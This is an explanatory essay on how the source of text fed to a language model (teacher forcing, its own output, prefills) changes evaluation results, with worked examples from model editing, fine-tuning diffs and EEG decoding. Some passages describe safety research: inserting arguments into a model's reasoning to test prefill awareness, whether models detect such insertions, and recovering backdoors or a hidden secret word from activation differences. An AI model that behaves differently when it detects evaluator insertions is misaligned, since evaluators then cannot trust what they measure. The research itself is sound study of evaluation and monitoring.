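# Whose text is fed to a language model, and how that changes what is measured

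## What teacher forcing is, and where the history comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers often study a model without letting it write anything. They use a method called teacher forcing, in which they feed the model a text from another source, token by token, and record its predictions, regardless of what it would have written itself. The text may be the correct answer to a test question, a transcript of another model at work, or a few words that an evaluator has put into the model's reply.

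A model's history is all the text in its context when it predicts the next token, and the source is whoever wrote that text. Changing the source can change a test's result even when the model stays the same.

### One token at a time

Take the sentence "The cat sat down" and treat each word as one token. Suppose that a model, with "The" as its history, gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. After "The cat" it gives "sat" 0.4, and after "The cat sat" it gives "down" 0.5. The probability of the whole continuation is the product, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. For any text of n tokens after a prompt c, the formula is

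P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model supplies only the factors on the right. The chain rule then defines the probability of the whole text as their product, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Each factor depends on the actual words of the text, including any to which the model gave low probability, so scoring a text this way is teacher forcing. Schmidt (2019) makes the same point about training in *Generalization in Generation*. When the aim is to make the training text as probable as possible, the chain rule requires correct histories.

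Writing works differently. The model predicts, the program draws a token from the prediction and adds it to the history, and the model predicts again from the longer history. This is free running. Here are both modes with the toy model:

| Step | History, teacher forcing | Probability of the given word | History, free running | Word drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | cat: 0.3 | The | dog |
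| 2 | The cat | sat: 0.4 | The dog | barked |
| 3 | The cat sat | down: 0.5 | The dog barked | loudly |

The two runs are identical at step 1. After that they share only the word "The", and free running does not show what the model would have predicted after "The cat". Free running has a 6% chance of producing the given sentence, as calculated from the formula.

Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term "teacher forcing" for a training technique in which they replaced the network's actual output with the correct one, wherever it was known, in later computation. *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-sequence Model Training* (2019) contrasts teacher forcing, where the output history is correct, with free running, where the model generates the history. Scheduled sampling, a training method from 2015, mixes the two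 by choosing at random, at each step, whether the correct token or the model's own token goes into the history. Such methods are meant to reduce exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct histories and generating from the model's own, which may contain errors.

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) calls teacher forcing the implicit standard for training transformers, the models behind current chatbots. The model takes in the whole text at once, and a mask hides later tokens from each position. Testers can use the same arrangement without changing the model, and it is efficient because one pass yields a prediction at every position. In free running, the model has to generate each token before it can predict the next.

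The two modes can give very different results for the same model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 factual questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and had another model check its replies against the reference answers. The replies disagreed with the reference on about 67% of the questions. On those questions, the model produced the exact reference answer 0.0% of the time, but under teacher forcing the reference token was its top choice at 37.6% of positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier tokens of the answer, which help the model predict the later ones. For example, once "Massachusetts" is in the history, "Institute of Technology" is a good guess whatever the question was.

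The gap between 37.6% and 0.0% overstates the contrast, because the model matched the reference's exact wording only 0.5% of the time even when its reply agreed with the reference. Comparing the teacher-forced scores with each other is more informative. They were 40.6% where the model had the fact and 37.6% where it did not, so most of the score seems to have come from the reference words fed to the model, and very little from having the fact.

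### What researchers measure

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. In the toy sentence, "cat" had a probability of 0.3, which gives a log loss of 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With a probability of 0.9, the log loss would have been 0.11. The total log loss for the three words is 1.20 + 0.92 + 0.69 = 2.81 nats, which is minus the logarithm of 0.06, the product of their probabilities.

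Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, regardless of which token came next. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens. An even split between "cat" and "dog" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has 0.06, and complete certainty has zero.

KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using one distribution to predict samples drawn from another. Suppose model A gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.5 each, while model B gives them 0.9 and 0.1. On words drawn from A, A's average log loss is 0.69 nats and B's is 1.20, so the divergence is 0.51 nats. If the words are drawn from B instead, the divergence is 0.37 nats, so the result depends on which model the samples come from.

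Some researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to a prediction. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers to do things like tell true statements from false ones. Probes and other detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a falsehood detector gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true ones 0.6 and 0.1, it scores the false statement higher in three of the four possible false-true pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

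### The same model, a different average

Measurements like these share one general form:

A(M, S) = the average of f(M, h) over histories h drawn from S

M is the tested model, h a history, S the source, and f whatever the researcher reads off. That could be the entropy of the next prediction, a probe's score, or simply 1 if the model's continuation is harmful and 0 if it is not. (AUROC takes a further step, since it compares scores on positive and negative cases, but those scores come from histories too.)

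Suppose there are only two histories. After "Once upon a", the model puts nearly all its probability on "time", and the entropy is 0.06 nats. After "My favourite animal is the", it splits its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The same model has an average entropy of 0.12 nats if the source supplies the first history nine times in ten, and 0.63 nats if it supplies it one time in ten.

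*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares a model's next-word predictions when the preceding text comes from real data and when the model wrote it. For each history, the paper measures the distance between the model's prediction for the next word and the true distribution of next words. It averages this distance separately over the two kinds of history, then takes the ratio of the averages.

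*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) bounds how much the average of a misalignment loss can change when the source of the text changes. The loss scores how badly a response goes wrong, from 0 to some maximum L. Its average over the model's own responses and its average over a fixed corpus differ by at most 2L times the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. The same reasoning applies to any bounded f(M, h), as long as M stays fixed.

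In the two-history world, L is 0.69 and the distance is 0.8, so the bound allows a gap of 1.11 nats, while the actual gap is 0.51. The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary for a quantity that is never negative, and dropping it lowers the limit to 0.55. Log loss has no upper limit, though, so a single token to which the model gave almost no probability can raise the average by any amount.

Real models show swings of this kind. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model above. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, which is near certainty, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, which is about as uncertain as a fair choice among five or six words. The web text also lacked chat formatting and covered different subjects, so the figures show only how much entropy can vary with the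 choice of text, not how much of the difference comes from authorship.

Researchers borrowed the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating models from stored data, treats a language model as a policy that maps prompts to responses. It describes off-policy evaluation as estimating how one policy performs from data that another produced. Text is on-policy if the tested model produced it in the context where it appears. If the model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, that answer is on-policy. Another model's answer put in its place is off-policy, and so is the tested model's own "Paris" if someone moves it to a different question.

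This also applies to two versions of one model. The open model OLMo-3, which Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied, has a checkpoint (a saved version) for the base model and one after each of three later stages of training. Text that the last checkpoint writes is borrowed text for the base model.

### How a conversation reaches the model

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. It has no separate record of which words in a conversation were its own. The software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and turns the list into one long sequence with markers to show where each message belongs. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and both perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

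The model receives the whole transcript afresh for each new turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, and adds that they can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input. Even with this storage, the model keeps no separate record of what it wrote, and its earlier turns reach it only as text under an assistant marker. This leaves open whether the model can tell from the words themselves that somebody else wrote them.

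This makes a prefill possible. Anthropic uses the term narrowly, for text that a developer writes in an assistant message at the end of the message list for the model to continue. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and gives three options, the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (", and Claude Opus 4.5 continues with "C". Anthropic's API accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and returns an error for later ones.

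Safety researchers need a wider sense of "prefill" that covers text placed anywhere on the assistant's side of the conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested three placements. In one example, the model reliably prefers indie games to blockbusters. They inserted an argument for blockbusters into its reasoning before the answer, or into the first 25 words or so of the answer. In the third version, they wrote a complete earlier reply favouring blockbusters and then had the user ask for a final choice. This method requires only an editable conversation history, so a ban on prefills in the narrow sense does not prevent it.

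### Three views of which text to use

Testers can put almost anything into the history, so they have to choose what to use. One view is that every model in a comparison should process the same fixed text, so that any difference in the numbers comes from the models. Another is that the tested model should write its own history, because that is what it will process in use. A third is that the evaluator should write the history for situations so rare that the model might never reach them unaided. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Text from another source is a fair substitute if mistakes in a model's own history do not build up, and if the model predicts much the same whoever wrote the text. An evaluator's insertions are safe to rely on if the model does not detect them, or at least does not behave differently when it does. Developers who test probes and monitors on other models' transcripts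 assume that the results carry over to the model they will actually monitor. Researchers who edit a model's reasoning to find out what caused a decision assume that the edited version affects the model as its own reasoning would. These questions become pressing when a developer has to choose the history on which to compare checkpoints from before and after a round of training.

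## The case for giving every model the same fixed text

When two models each write their own answer to a question, the answers differ in length, wording and sometimes subject. If one model is less certain than the other, the cause may be the model or the text. Giving both models the same text removes that doubt. Both then predict the hundredth token from the same 99 tokens, so if one gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.2, the preceding text cannot account for the difference.

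A fixed text also removes chance from the measurement. A model that writes its answer draws each token at random, so its score on the same question can change between attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a test score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Suppose that a model's chance p of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The choice of questions then contributes Var(p) = 1/12, and the random answers contribute the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. A tester who reads off the probability of the correct letter in a multiple-choice test gets p directly, which removes the 1/6, or two-thirds of the variance. Averaging six answers to each question would remove only five-ninths. Miller recommends reading off the probability for tests that a model answers straight away.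 If the model reasons in writing first, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning it generates.

Grading a model's written answer as right or wrong gives one number per question, while scoring the model on a 50-token reference answer gives 50 log losses. The extra detail helps most with models too weak to get anything right. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the usual scores on many benchmarks with the log loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text. It compared them by signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far a benchmark separates models relative to its random variation. Switching to log loss raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

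Log loss can be steady and still reflect the size of a model's vocabulary instead of its knowledge. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) describes a test of untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they all had an accuracy of 22.95%, because they always picked the first option. Their log loss on the correct option ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte, depending only on vocabulary size. This can distort comparisons between models from different developers, but it seldom affects comparisons between checkpoints of one model, which normally share a vocabulary.

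### Why pairing reduces variance

Some texts are hard for every model. If A and B run on different texts, B may look better only because its texts were easier. If they run on the same texts, the tester can subtract one log loss from the other, text by text, and most of the difficulty cancels. Here is an invented case with four texts:

| Text | A's log loss | B's log loss | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
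| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

A's average is lower by 0.15. If the tester treats the two middle columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of that difference is 0.92, and the lead looks like noise. The standard error of the last column is 0.03. For n texts, with a and b standing for the two models' losses, the formula is

Var(average difference) = [Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n

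The covariance measures how much the two models agree on which texts are hard. It is zero when the models are given different texts, and the more they agree on the same texts, the more pairing reduces the variance. In Miller's worked example, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing halves the variance from 1/6 to 1/12 before dividing by n. (The paper prints 1/9, but its own inputs give 1/12.) Miller expects some positive correlation even between unrelated models, and two checkpoints of one model very likely agree more closely than that.

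In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much pairing and averaging reduce noise when models write their own answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Teacher forcing avoids this randomness without repeated sampling, but it measures the probability of a given text rather than the success rate of the model's own answers.

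The same logic extends to more than two language models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a term for each question's difficulty. With only two language models, this method gives Miller's paired formula.

Fixed texts also make very large comparisons practical. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) ran the same 10,000 passages, of about 970 bytes each, through 1,018 models. Each model needed only one pass over the passages, which took about ten minutes on a single graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. If the models had been compared on text they wrote themselves, every model would have had to process what every other model wrote. The 10,000 log-likelihoods for each model predicted its average score on six benchmarks with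 a correlation of 0.976, although this may have been easier because some of the models were closely related.

### Hidden reasoning steps, read along a fixed answer

Some experimental models reason without writing. They go through a set number of hidden steps, each a long list of numbers, and then answer. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, with six hidden steps each. To measure how much each step affects the later ones, they overwrote step t with zeros, let the model recompute what followed, and took a reading at a later step s.

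They could have let the model write an answer at step s and checked whether it had changed. Instead they fed in the correct answer, in a set form such as "The answer is 360", and recorded the model's prediction at every token of it, with and without the overwriting. The influence of step t on step s is the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over the L tokens of the answer:

W(t, s) = (1/L) × Σ KL( p(· | a₁ … aₗ₋₁), p′(· | a₁ … aₗ₋₁) ), summed over l = 1 to L

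Here p is the prediction at step s in the undisturbed run, p′ is the prediction after the researchers zeroed step t, and the a's are the tokens of the correct answer. Li and colleagues say they use this method because it separates the effect of zeroing the step from the randomness of sampling, which matters most when the answer is short. A three-digit answer may change by chance, or stay the same even though the probabilities behind it change a lot.

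On GSM8K, at least 60% of the influence in models that reason in words ran between neighbouring steps. In the models with hidden steps, much more of the influence skipped from early steps to late ones, and in Coconut it often went straight to the last step.

This kind of experiment is about as well suited to a fixed text as any could be, because the model, the question and the answer tokens are the same in both runs and only the zeroed step differs. The choice of text still matters, because when the model would have got the sum wrong, it predicts the last digit after correct digits that it would not have written.

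The results also depend on how support for an answer is measured. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways on repeated attempts. Under teacher forcing, the less favoured answer had little support at any step, as if the model had settled early. But a probe on the same hidden steps showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. Low support under teacher forcing therefore does not rule out that the alternative is still present in the activations.

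### What fine-tuning leaves behind on unrelated text

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, and narrow fine-tuning uses data on a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could identify that subject by giving the model unrelated text. They used 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been taught false facts through invented documents, some had been trained to give bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

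The researchers ran each model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. At each position j they subtracted the original's activations h in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged over the texts:

δⱼ = average of [ hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original) ]

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's depends on both models being given the same tokens. Whatever the text contributes to both sets of activations then cancels, leaving the change that training made.

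They turned δ into words by inserting it into the model's activations at the end of a prompt that repeats tokens, then noting which tokens the model predicted. Depending on the type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning subject. For a model with false beliefs about cake baking, these tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model fine-tuned to prefer cats began to write about "a cozy cat coffee".

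GPT-5, acting as an automated investigator, then tried to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and could prompt both models and compare their replies. With the δ results and five prompts, it got at least the broad subject right for 91% of the models. Without the δ results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It reached one of the top two grades, which required specific details, for 30% of the models with δ and 1% without. With δ and no prompts, it still got the broad subject right for 82%. The models from the guessing game were an exception, because their replies openly mentioned the game and so prompting alone worked well.

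A short text is enough for this, because a token's activations depend only on the tokens before it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which applies the method to the search for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), notes that only the first few tokens of each text need to be run through the models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers recovered the secret word from most of the guessing-game models using a system trained to put activations into words. They could often recover it from the tokens that mark the assistant's turn, before the fine-tuned model had written anything.

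It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary training. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, since a model trained only on data about cakes can lower its loss by favouring cakes everywhere, including on web text. Mixing in unrelated training data weakened the trace, and when there was as much unrelated data as original data, the investigator on average could no longer identify even the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Feeding a model unrelated text can reveal narrow training because the resulting change appears on almost any text, but finding a change that appears only in certain situations requires text that contains them.

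A better reading method recovers part of the loss. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) also used a fixed set of general texts, but compared the two models' scores for every possible next token and counted which tokens' scores fine-tuning had raised most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data. The choice of text still mattered. For models whose behaviour depended on the language of the question, a multilingual collection revealed behaviours that an English one had missed.

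### The source favours the model nearest to it

Testers also often compare two models' log losses on a shared text. Unlike the uses above, this comparison is meant to show which model is better. The main objection to fixed text is that its author influences the result.

Let S be the source, w a text drawn from it, M any model, and KL(S, M) the divergence when M predicts text from S. M's average log loss on that text is

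E[−ln M(w)] = E[−ln S(w)] + E[ln (S(w) / M(w))] = H(S) + KL(S, M)

The first step only adds and subtracts ln S(w). H(S) is the entropy of the source, and it is the same for every model that reads the text. It cancels when the tester subtracts A's loss from B's:

B's loss − A's loss = KL(S, B) − KL(S, A)

If model A wrote the text, KL(A, A) is zero, so A leads model B by KL(A, B), which is never negative. If B wrote it, B leads by KL(B, A). This holds whatever the quality of the text, because even a model that writes nonsense predicts its own nonsense best. If a third party wrote the text, the model with the smaller divergence from that writer leads.

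Suppose that there are only two possible tokens. A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

| Source of the text | Source's probabilities | A's log loss | B's log loss | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.551 | A by 0.226 |
| Third party | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.545 | 0.592 | A by 0.047 |
| Third party | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.612 | B by 0.042 |
| B | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.984 | 0.673 | B by 0.311 |

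(The leads are calculated from unrounded losses.) Neither model changes from row to row, but a shift of five percentage points in the source can reverse their order. "Nearest" here means nearest in KL divergence. A source at 0.75 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.6, yet B leads because A loses 2.30 nats every time the second token comes up. The models tie when the source is at about 0.774.

Real texts have many tokens, and the chain rule from the previous section carries the argument over to them. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

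ln (A(w) / B(w)) = Σ ln (A(wₙ | hₙ) / B(wₙ | hₙ))

where hₙ is the history before token n. Now average over texts that A writes. For any given history, the average of the n-th term over A's next token is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that point. Therefore

KL(A, B) = Σ E[ KL( A(· | hₙ), B(· | hₙ) ) ], with every history hₙ drawn from A

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this sum to get steadier estimates. They sample the texts from A, but at each history they compute the divergence from the full next-token predictions, whereas the usual method uses only the token sampled from A. They prove that the variance of their estimate is never higher than with the usual method. The usual method can also give negative estimates, although the KL divergence is never negative.

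Where the histories come from matters as much as the sum. Suppose the two-token models also predict a second step. Their predictions are identical when the first step produced the first token, but when it produced the second token, A predicts 0.9 and 0.1 where B predicts 0.1 and 0.9, a divergence of 1.76 nats. That history occurs in 10% of A's texts, so it adds 0.18 to KL(A, B), and in 40% of B's texts, so it adds 0.70 to KL(B, A). Averaging the same next-token divergences over web text gives a third figure, which depends on how often that history occurs in the web text.

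In published comparisons, some models have had an advantage on text from collections they were trained on. The 10,000 passages in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* came from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and models trained on the Pile had better log-likelihoods than expected from their benchmark scores. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, ran 552 models on fixed pairs of prompts and responses from two training collections, Tulu3 and Infinity-Instruct. They list four models before and after further training. SmolTulu, which its developers trained on Tulu3, gained 108.4 in average log-likelihood on the Tulu3 responses and lost 34.5 on the Infinity-Instruct responses. Teleut-7b, also trained on Tulu3, gained 43.3 and lost 9.9. For each of the other two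 models, log-likelihood moved in the same direction on both collections.

A similar bias appears when testers fix the scoring model and vary which model wrote the text. In an example from *SOL* (2026), GPT-2 Large scores its own text as better than text from GPT-2 XL, the more powerful model.

### Stating the bias, and using several sources

Defenders of fixed text can accept all of the mathematics. If the purpose is to predict human writing, then the tester wants to measure how close each model is to human writing, and the comparison described by the identity is fair. Favoring models that are closer to human writing becomes a bias only when somebody treats the result as a judgment of the models in general. A report can mostly avoid this problem by naming the source of the text. The claim "A predicts this collection of web text better than B" is true as it stands, and another tester can check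 it on the same passages.

Some measures are also less sensitive to the source. Along with the lead, a tester can compute the variance across texts of the difference in log loss. Half of that variance approximates the KL divergence between the two models, provided that both are close to the source. In the two-token example, it is 0.26 with the source at 0.80 and 0.30 with the source at 0.75, so it changes little around the point where the lead switches from one model to the other. It is 0.14 on A's text and 0.39 on B's, while the true divergences are 0.226 and 0.311. The match is poorer here because these two models are far apart. Oyama and colleagues compared the approximation with estimates from the models' own text. The order of model pairs by distance was much the same under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for 24. Fixed text therefore seems to be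 a good guide to how far apart two models are, but a much weaker guide to which is ahead.

A tester can make a ranking of models more reliable by using text from more than one source. If model A leads on web text, on textbooks and on the writing of two unrelated models, its lead does not depend on one author's habits. If the ranking changes with the source, the tester learns which kinds of text each model is strong on. When comparing two checkpoints, the tester can include text written by each, which shows the advantage each has on its own text. But the tester then has to decide how much weight to give the models' own writing compared with text from elsewhere.

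## The case for letting each model build its own history

When a deployed model answers a question, its history contains its own earlier words, including any mistakes, and no reference answer. The main argument for testing a model on its own text is that a score measured with a correct history describes a situation that never occurs in use. In the notation of the first section, users experience A(M, M), where the model is its own source, while a test on reference text measures A(M, S) for some other source S.

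Fang, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers*, tested a system that looks up passages in Wikipedia to answer a series of questions. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 42.3 out of 100 when the history held the correct answers to earlier questions, and 38.4 when it held the system's own answers. Fang and colleagues treat the higher figure as an upper bound, since the correct answers aren't available when the system is in use.

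The same effect can appear in a single short answer. Suppose a model is asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the reference answer is "Horacio Coppola", and each name counts as one token. If the model would begin its answer with "Walter", it loses the mark for that token under teacher forcing. The tester then puts "Horacio" into the history, which makes "Coppola" easy to guess. The model scores one half, even though its own answer would have been wrong from the first word.

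If the model always writes its top choice, the two modes can give different scores only because of this partial credit. Up to the first mistake, the model's own history and the reference history are identical, so the predictions are too. Scores can differ only on the tokens after that mistake, where only teacher forcing has corrected the history. A tester who gave credit only when every token was right would get the same result from both modes, provided the free-running answer stopped at the length of the reference.

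### Edited facts

The Grete Stern question comes from research on model editing, which tries to change single facts in a trained model without retraining it. For years, researchers reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a new set of questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing. On average, the edits succeeded 95.6% of the time under the usual test and 38.9% under a more realistic one. The average also fell between the two tests on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% and from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

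The realistic test differed from the usual one in four ways. It put task instructions before the question, let the model write its own answer, had another language model judge the answer as right or wrong instead of counting matching tokens, and let the answer run until the model stopped. The usual test had cut the answer off at the length of the reference. Yang and colleagues then varied these features separately, with five methods and 3,000 questions on Llama-3-8b. Their results can be lined up so that each column adds one change to the column before it (success rates in percent):

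| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | Own history | Judged right or wrong | Natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Switching from teacher forcing to the model's own history lowered scores by between 7.9 points (ROME) and 37.6 points (GRACE). This drop was 18% to 38% of each method's total fall, so teacher forcing explains a substantial part of the inflation, but less than half, for every method. GRACE and WISE, which store new facts in an added memory and leave the original parameters unchanged, had the largest drops, both at this step and overall.

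These shares depend on the order of the changes. Without the task instructions, the same switch did not lower FT-M's score, lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and GRACE by less than 4 points each, and lowered WISE's by 14.3. When the test question is worded exactly like the one used for the edit, the model rarely makes a first mistake, so the reference history has little to correct.

The last column arguably counts against teacher forcing too. Edited models often continue past the end of the answer, which they can't do when they read along a reference answer. One of them answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, as intended, and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Counting the natural stop as part of the same problem raises the combined share to between 68% and 78% for every method except GRACE, whose score by then had almost no room left to fall.

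GRACE's 41.2% is suspicious, given that the model wrote hardly any correct answers. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline that helps to explain it. Without any edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% under teacher forcing on the answers the researchers planned to insert, but 18.1% when it wrote its own answers. GRACE's result with instructions is probably not much better than no editing.

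Comparing edited models with this baseline makes teacher forcing look less harmful. AlphaEdit, a newer method, scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it, gains of 50.4 and 59.9 points over the unedited model. UltraEdit, another recent method, gained 44.1 points with teacher forcing and 40.4 without it. Much of the inflation was therefore in the scores themselves rather than in the improvement from editing. But teacher forcing also shrank AlphaEdit's lead over UltraEdit from 19.5 points to 6.3.

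Teacher forcing can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reported scores with and without teacher forcing. With it, AlphaEdit beat their own method, GLIME, by 98.6% to 95.8%. When the model wrote its own answers, GLIME won by 77.2% to 20.1%. On paraphrased questions, however, both methods scored somewhat higher without teacher forcing, so teacher forcing doesn't always inflate scores.

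A good free-running score also doesn't prove that an edit has taken hold. Gu and colleagues gave the edited models a multiple-choice version of each question, with both the old and new answers among the options. The model edited with UltraEdit wrote the new answer 58.5% of the time but picked it from the list only 37.3% of the time, while the unedited model picked it 33.7% of the time.

### Text decoded from brain recordings

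Teacher forcing did more damage in research that tries to turn brain activity into text. The recordings are electroencephalograms (EEGs), which measure electrical activity through the scalp while a volunteer reads. The system converts the signal for each word into input for a pretrained language model, which then produces the sentence. Published systems scored respectably, but their developers had usually tested them with the correct previous words in the history. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one well-known system justified this as a way to keep errors from accumulating.

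Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, added a control that earlier work had left out. They trained the same system, which uses the language model BART, once on real recordings and once on random numbers, then tested each version on both. The scores below are BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
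|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, and a system trained and tested without brain recordings scored as well as one that used them.

The reason is that a language model can predict a good deal of a sentence from its earlier words alone. Let x be the recording, h the correct words so far and w the next word. Then

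ln P(w | x, h) = ln P(w | h) + ln [ P(w | x, h) / P(w | h) ]

The first term on the right is the language prior, meaning what the model can predict without any recording. The second term is what the recording adds. Teacher forcing keeps the first term high at every position, because h is always correct, so the total can be high even when the second term is zero. Noise has no information about the sentence, so if a system scores the same on noise as on EEG, its score is no evidence that it uses the EEG.

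One test sentence contained the word "Tinseltown". Under teacher forcing, the system trained on EEG produced "depthsseltown" and the system trained on noise produced "sameseltown". Neither predicted the beginning of the word, but both completed it once the correct beginning was in the history. This is the "Massachusetts" effect that Liu and colleagues described for factual answers.

Without the correct words, the system can use only the recording. If it has learned nothing from the recording, it produces sentences that were common in its training text, which here included many Wikipedia biographies. For the sentence "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one", the EEG system produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

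Anyone who reads that output can see that the system does not work, but the free-running scores alone would not have shown why. The noise control showed that the system was ignoring its input, because the free-running scores, too, were the same for EEG and noise. That control works in either mode. Free running also rewards the language prior, though in a different way. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) describes a later system that writes fluent sentences from pure noise, and whose score drops sharply when the researchers remove the stock openings from the test sentences.

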